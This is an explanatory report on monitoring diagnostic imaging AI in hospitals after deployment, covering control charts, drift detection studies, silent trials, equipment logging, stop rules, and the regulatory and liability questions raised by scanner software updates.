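The department should keep these counts separately for each machine and software version. Suppose five machines each image 100 patients a week, the AI normally flags 10% of them, and an update raises the rate on one machine to 30%. The overall rate would rise only to 14%. Under the limits explained below, the department would miss that rise about half the time, but if it tracked the affected machine separately, it would detect the change within the week 99% of the time.

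### A control chart for the recall rate

A control chart plots a measure over time between two limits that chance alone should rarely cross. If the normal recall rate is p and each point on the chart covers n cases, the standard deviation of a point is √(p(1 − p)/n). The usual limits lie three standard deviations (three sigma) on either side of p. With a recall rate of 10% and 100 cases a day, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so the limits are 1% and 19%.

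A rise to 30%, about the size of the jump after the Scottish software upgrade, has a 99% chance of crossing the upper limit on the first day. If nothing changes, a daily point crosses it about once in 500 days. That is tolerable for one chart, but a department with 15 such charts would get a false alarm roughly every 34 days.

Smaller changes need more cases per point.

| Cases per point | Upper limit | Chance that a point shows a rise to 13% | Chance that a point shows a rise to 30% |
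|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one day) | 19% | 3% | 99% |
| 500 (one week) | 14% | 23% | over 99% |
| 2,000 (four weeks) | 12% | 90% | over 99% |

Daily charts are nearly useless for detecting a fall in the recall rate. If the rate halves to 5%, only a day with no positive results is below the chart's lower limit of 1%, and the chance of such a day is 0.6%. A monthly chart with 2,000 cases per point has a lower limit of 8%, which a fall to 5% is almost certain to cross. A falling recall rate can mean that the AI is missing disease, so a department should run both a daily and a monthly chart.

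A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the evidence from one case to the next, so it needs no fixed batches. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used one that also allows for each patient's age and sex. A statistical model first estimates the probability p that the AI would normally flag this patient. To look for a doubling of the odds of a positive result, the standard version of the chart then adds

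ln(2/(1 + p)) if the AI flags the case, or ln(1/(1 + p)) if it does not,

and resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative. For a patient with p = 0.1, a positive result adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. If p is 0.3, a positive result adds only 0.43, because it is less surprising. While the AI behaves normally, the total stays close to zero. If the odds double, which takes a 10% recall rate to about 18%, the total rises by about 3 for every 100 cases until it crosses the alarm limit.

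Luis and colleagues tested these charts at one large NHS trust by running two commercial AI products on past chest X-rays. They used 5,000 simulated runs to set the alarm limits so that a stable AI would cause a false alarm about 5% of the time. Most findings stayed stable. Nobody had introduced a new scanner, so the test doesn't show whether the charts would have detected one. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

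Over ten sessions in three months, the same project tracked how often readers at that trust and a second one accepted the AI's output. Acceptance stayed level at one trust and rose at the other. The team takes the rise as a sign of growing automation bias, although readers may also have been getting used to the software, so a department can't assume that less disagreement means a better AI. Counts of disagreements are more trustworthy if readers record their opinion before they see the AI's.

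### Why a fall in sensitivity takes months to confirm

Suppose a screening programme finds 8 cancers per 1,000 women and a new device lowers the AI's sensitivity from 90% to 75%. Among 10,000 women, about 80 have cancer. At 90% sensitivity, the AI flags 72 of them on average, with a standard deviation of √(80 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 2.7, so the lower three-sigma limit is about 64. At 75%, it flags 60 on average, and the count has about an 82% chance of falling below that limit.

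At 100 women a day, those 10,000 examinations take five months. By then the AI will have missed about 20 cancers instead of 8. The department also needs to know which women had cancer, and some cancers that both the AI and the reader missed are found only when symptoms appear or at the next screening round. If the AI's result influences who has a biopsy, the known cancers will include too many that it flagged, so its sensitivity will look higher than it is.

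Recall charts only partly fill this gap, because a device that weakens the sign of cancer can leave the recall rate almost unchanged, as in the worked example near the start. The best early evidence of that fault is cancers that the reader found and the AI missed, since biopsy results usually arrive within weeks.

### Tests of drift detection on clinical images

Drift is distribution shift that arises after a clinic starts using an AI. A drift test compares a batch of recent cases with a reference batch from a period when the AI worked well. The test can compare the AI's scores, the images or the settings in the image headers.

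*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case in which such monitoring caught a change of measuring equipment, though for a blood test. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, was monitoring each input to a program that predicts hospital admissions. After March 2023 its laboratories moved to a new kit for measuring an enzyme, and the values shifted gradually. The monitoring raised an alarm in the middle of that year. The enzyme apparently had little weight in the prediction, so the delay mattered less than it would have for an important input.

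*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* provides the most direct evidence on scanners. It simulated new equipment by changing the mix of six mammography machines in the test batch. One drift test compared the classifier's outputs on this batch with its outputs on a reference batch. Others passed the images through a separate network and compared their features. With 250 examinations, the test on outputs detected only 25% of the equipment changes, while the tests on features detected at least 80%, unless the separate network was untrained. The test on outputs did better when the share of each diagnosis changed instead.

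A clinic should therefore run both tests, although a missed alarm from the output test is not always a failure. The classifier in that experiment rated breast density, and a new machine that hardly changed its outputs may have done little harm. The feature test worked well even with a network trained only on everyday photographs, so a clinic would not have to train its own network.

*An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* also tested a sudden switch to X-rays from another manufacturer's machines. The switch clearly triggered the drift test (p < 0.001), and the AI's AUC fell. The test also responded to a sudden change in the patients' ages and, more weakly, to a switch to emergency department images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated 60 days at 100 images a day and detected a switch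 from one chest X-ray collection to another, though the collections differ in their patients as well as their machines.

A test that needs many images can be too slow. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. When they raised the share of men in batches of 500 images, their combined test of images and outputs never came close to raising an alarm, however large the increase. With 4,000 images, it detected an increase of 40%. A clinic taking 100 X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect that many. These results can't be used to predict how fast the test would detect a new scanner, because the team changed the patients and their diseases but never the equipment.

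Kore and colleagues used the arrival of COVID-19 patients in 2020 as a natural experiment. Their combined test detected the change after a delay, while the classifier's average AUC barely changed. They conclude that performance figures are a poor way to detect drift. But if the classifier really did work as well as before, an alarm would have taken up clinic staff's time without preventing any errors.

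Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, tried to make alarms follow the AI's performance more closely. Their system compares the last 30 days of chest X-rays with a reference period, using header fields (such as the manufacturer and X-ray exposure), image features and the AI's scores. It combines these comparisons into one number, giving more weight to those that tracked the AI's performance in earlier labelled data.

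The team then altered a year of X-rays from a Spanish hospital. When it added side views, which the AI had not been trained to read, the AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and then to about 0.75 when only side views remained. The combined number fell each time. It also fell sharply when the team added children's X-rays, although the AI lost less accuracy on those. Side views and children's chests are much easier to recognise as unfamiliar than images altered by a software update, and the study did not test a change of scanner. A 30-day window also delays the alarm, because ten days after a change only about a third of the images in the window were taken after it.

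### Detecting a change and predicting its harm

A drift test can raise an alarm over changes that do not affect the AI's answers. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two public chest X-ray networks. The last layer of each network multiplies 1,024 features by a set of weights, and some changes to the features cancel out exactly in that step, leaving the output the same. The team made six such changes. A monitor that compared features raised an alarm for all six, and one that compared outputs raised none.

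They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as adding noise or blur, and compared batches of 200. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. They measured harm mainly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for disease, 0 for none). The average change in the AI's probabilities predicted this harm best, and the two feature measures did no better than assuming an average loss every time. But a feature measure was the best predictor of losses in AUC. The alterations were artificial, and both networks performed below the standard the team had set in advance, so the percentages won't carry over to a clinic. The result is still a reason not to switch off an AI merely because the image features have changed.

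*Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues, 2026) goes further and estimates how much accuracy an AI will lose on unfamiliar heart ultrasound images. The researchers trained networks on each of five datasets to outline the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, and tested them on the others. They described every image by its brightness, texture, sharpness and geometry. A statistical model then used the differences between a test image and the training images to predict the loss of overlap between the network's outline and the reference outline.

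On test datasets that were new to it, the model explained 61% of the variation in these losses, and its predictions were off by about 0.08 on average, on a scale where perfect overlap is 1. That is accurate enough to distinguish a small loss from a severe one, since networks trained on one French dataset, CAMUS, lost between 0.23 and 0.42 on other datasets. The model explained only 48% of the variation for networks whose training dataset was new to it. The fullest set of descriptors also required an outline of the heart chamber, which a clinic would not have for new images. With whole-image descriptors alone, the share explained for new pairs of datasets fell from 61% to 48%.

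Much of the loss came from framing rather than the scanner. Cropping every image to the ultrasound beam's fan shape raised the overlap for one pair of datasets from 0.30 to 0.78. Elyasi and colleagues could not separate the effect of the manufacturer from the effect of the dataset, and GE images from CAMUS looked different from GE images in the other collections. The study is about outlining, so someone would have to repeat it for diagnoses before a clinic used such forecasts to decide whether to allow an AI on a new machine.

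### False alarms when the patients change

Suppose an AI flags 5% of patients under 60 and 15% of older ones, and the clinic sees equal numbers of each, so the recall rate is 10%. If the clinic sees only patients over 60 for a week, the rate rises to 15%, and a weekly chart of 500 cases with a limit of 14% will probably raise an alarm even though the AI hasn't changed. In the Ontario study, increasing the share of patients aged 18 to 35 by 5% was enough to trigger the drift test.

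Separate charts for each age group would remove this false alarm, and so would the age adjustment in the FAMOS charts. Neither helps when patients differ in a way that nobody records, such as when a new referral rule sends sicker patients of the same age.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* offers a way to recognise a change in how common the disease is:

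1. The program checks whether the outputs or the image features have changed.
2. If so, it estimates the new prevalence from the classifier's outputs.
3. It draws a new reference batch with that prevalence.
4. It compares the image features again. If the difference has gone, prevalence explains the alarm. If it remains, the images have changed too.
5. If the images have changed, it compares the outputs with both reference batches to decide whether prevalence changed as well.

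With 500 images, or 250 mammography examinations, the method correctly identified a change of equipment 89% of the time on average. But it can't distinguish a new scanner from a change in the patients, such as a larger share of women, because both change the images without necessarily changing the prevalence. The equipment log can often show which occurred, because a scanner update affects one machine from a particular date, while a change in referrals usually shows up on several machines at once.

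### A silent trial before use

A department can test the AI by running it on its own patients for a few weeks without showing anyone the results. If the recall rate is near 10%, about 900 cases from a device are enough to estimate it to within 2 percentage points, which takes nine days at 100 cases a day. Google tested its AI this way in London and found the unsuitable thresholds before they could affect anyone's care.

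A silent trial of 900 women in screening is too small to measure sensitivity, because only about seven of them will have cancer. The department should add past cases with known diagnoses from the same device and software version. Even with 80 cancers and a true sensitivity of 90%, the estimate would still be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way.

Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, introduces its AI tools in stages, as described in *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026). The team first checks on a limited scale that each tool receives the right images and runs fast enough. Volunteer radiologists then test it in their normal work. If that goes well, the tool usually becomes available at one site and later at others. Mayo has introduced 17 of its own tools this way, and together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs or process images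 and don't diagnose disease, so a classifier might need a longer trial.

### Keeping track of the equipment

Many departments will want a fixed reference set, a stored collection of images with known diagnoses. Staff can rerun the AI on this set after each AI update, and any change in the scores must come from the AI. This test can't detect the effect of a scanner update, though, because the stored images were produced with the scanner's old software.

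For mammography, a clinic may be able to isolate a software update's effect before the machine goes back into use. If the clinic had saved the raw images of a few hundred women, and the manufacturer could process them with both the old and the new software, the clinic could compare the AI's two scores for each woman. Most clinics would have to start saving raw images first.

The department needs advance notice of every change to its scanners. It can require this in its contracts with manufacturers and log the date, the machine, and the old and new versions. If it has several machines of one model, it should upgrade one a few weeks before the rest. The machines not yet upgraded then show what the recall rate would have been without the upgrade.

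Changes that look trivial also belong in the log. At Mayo, weekly runs of one brain MRI program dropped to zero because someone had renamed a scan series and the routing software no longer recognised it. Cook and colleagues found the fault from a weekly email of run counts and a control chart. The clinic's monitoring also raises an alert when a new scanner model appears or a setting goes outside its previous range.

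New photon-counting CT scanners caused a less obvious problem there. A program that outlines arteries in the head and neck often crashed on their images, and specialists then had to draw the outlines by hand, which raised the median turnaround from 19 to 44 minutes. The error reports seemed unrelated until the annual review compared all the failures by scanner and setting. It showed that the program failed on images larger than 512 × 512 pixels and slices thinner than 0.5 mm. The team stopped sending it such images and began work on a new version. These failures were visible because the program produced no output. Wrong scores from a classifier on the same images would have been much harder to notice.

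### When to suspend the AI and how to report errors

*Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that hospitals name someone to own the monitoring and agree "stop rules" in advance. Without such a rule, staff may argue for weeks about whether a rise in recalls is real. A simple one for the clinic in the example could be:

| What happens | What the department does |
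|---|---|
| A machine has a model or software version that is not on the approved list | Switch the AI off for that machine |
| One daily recall figure is outside the limits | Check the equipment log and the mix of patients, and look again the next day |
| Two daily figures in a row are above the upper limit | Switch the AI off for that machine and tell the manufacturer |
| The monthly recall figure is below the lower limit | Switch the AI off for that machine and review recent negative results |

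Two high days in a row would occur by chance about once in 250,000 pairs of days. After a rise to 30%, the first two days would both be high 98% of the time. After a suspension, someone also has to review the cases since the change. This is most urgent in triage, where nobody may have read the images that the AI labeled negative.

For products that report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the AI classified as normal. The article warns against relying on error reports alone, because staff rarely file them for medical devices. It recommends both local and national reporting routes, since a pattern of errors may not be visible in any single hospital.

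An error report is more useful if it records the scanner, its software version and the AI's version. Hospitals also need to keep the monitoring data. FAMOS deleted raw data after 30 days, and Luis and colleagues could not analyse the images and AI outputs from their second site because they tried to extract them too late.

### What the law requires

The binding rules apply mainly to manufacturers. In the United States, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations for the main types of diagnostic image-analysis software require the labelling to describe compatible imaging hardware and protocols. The regulations don't mention the scanner's software version, so a label may list a scanner but not the software versions the company tested.

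If a medical device may have contributed to a death, American hospitals must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer. If it may have contributed to a serious injury, they must report that to the manufacturer. They would not normally have to report a jump in false alarms. Federal mammography rules require a physicist to test a machine after a major component changes, but the physicist checks the image and the dose, not the AI's output.

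The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to identify the equipment that users can safely combine with their product and any known restrictions on those combinations. Manufacturers must also collect evidence about the product throughout its life and report serious incidents. Great Britain has had similar surveillance rules for manufacturers since June 2025. None of these rules requires a hospital to keep a control chart for each scanner.

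The EU's AI Act will put more direct duties on hospitals. For high-risk AI, which includes most diagnostic imaging software, a hospital will have to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the provider if the hospital has reason to think it poses a risk. The hospital will also have to ensure that any input data it controls suit the system's purpose. That duty could apply to a hospital that runs the AI on images from an unsupported scanner.

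These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### What regulators and professional bodies advise

Companies usually follow FDA guidance, though it isn't binding, because it sets out what the agency expects in an application. One guidance document covers predetermined change control plans, in which a company describes how it intends to modify its AI and test each modification. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but it has to keep to the plan. A plan could let an AI company add support for a new scanner, but it does not control what the scanner's manufacturer does.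 A draft guidance from January 2025 also recommends that companies plan how they will monitor performance after sale.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a voluntary recognition programme, ARCH-AI, for departments that keep an inventory of their AI products, monitor their performance and have a group to oversee them. Its Assess-AI registry collects AI results from participating sites and compares them with radiologists' reports. The ACR and four other radiology societies also recommend monitoring in their joint statement on AI tools. Cook and colleagues note that their tracking of image settings follows such advice. A department that ignores this advice breaks no law, but may find its practice harder to defend if a patient is harmed.

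### Responsibility for a scanner update

None of these rules makes a single party responsible when a scanner manufacturer's update changes the scores from another company's AI. The scanner manufacturer has to show that its machine still makes good images for its intended use, normally reading by clinicians, but it has no general duty to test every AI a customer might connect.

The AI manufacturer has to state which equipment its product supports and investigate problems that users report. If it claims to support a scanner model without limiting the versions, it has little basis for blaming the hospital for installing an ordinary update. But it may not know about the update until a customer tells it.

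The hospital is often the only party that knows both products are in use and when the update will happen. It is therefore best placed to prevent the error, even where the law puts most duties on the manufacturers. If the hospital keeps using the AI on a version that the label excludes, or after its own charts show a fault, it bears more of the responsibility.

National law and the facts of the case determine who would have to compensate a patient. A new EU product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for defects that its own updates cause. It may still be hard to say which product was defective if the scanner's new images are better for radiologists but worse for the AI. A contract can at least settle in advance who gives notice of an update, who tests the AI on it and who pays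 for the test.
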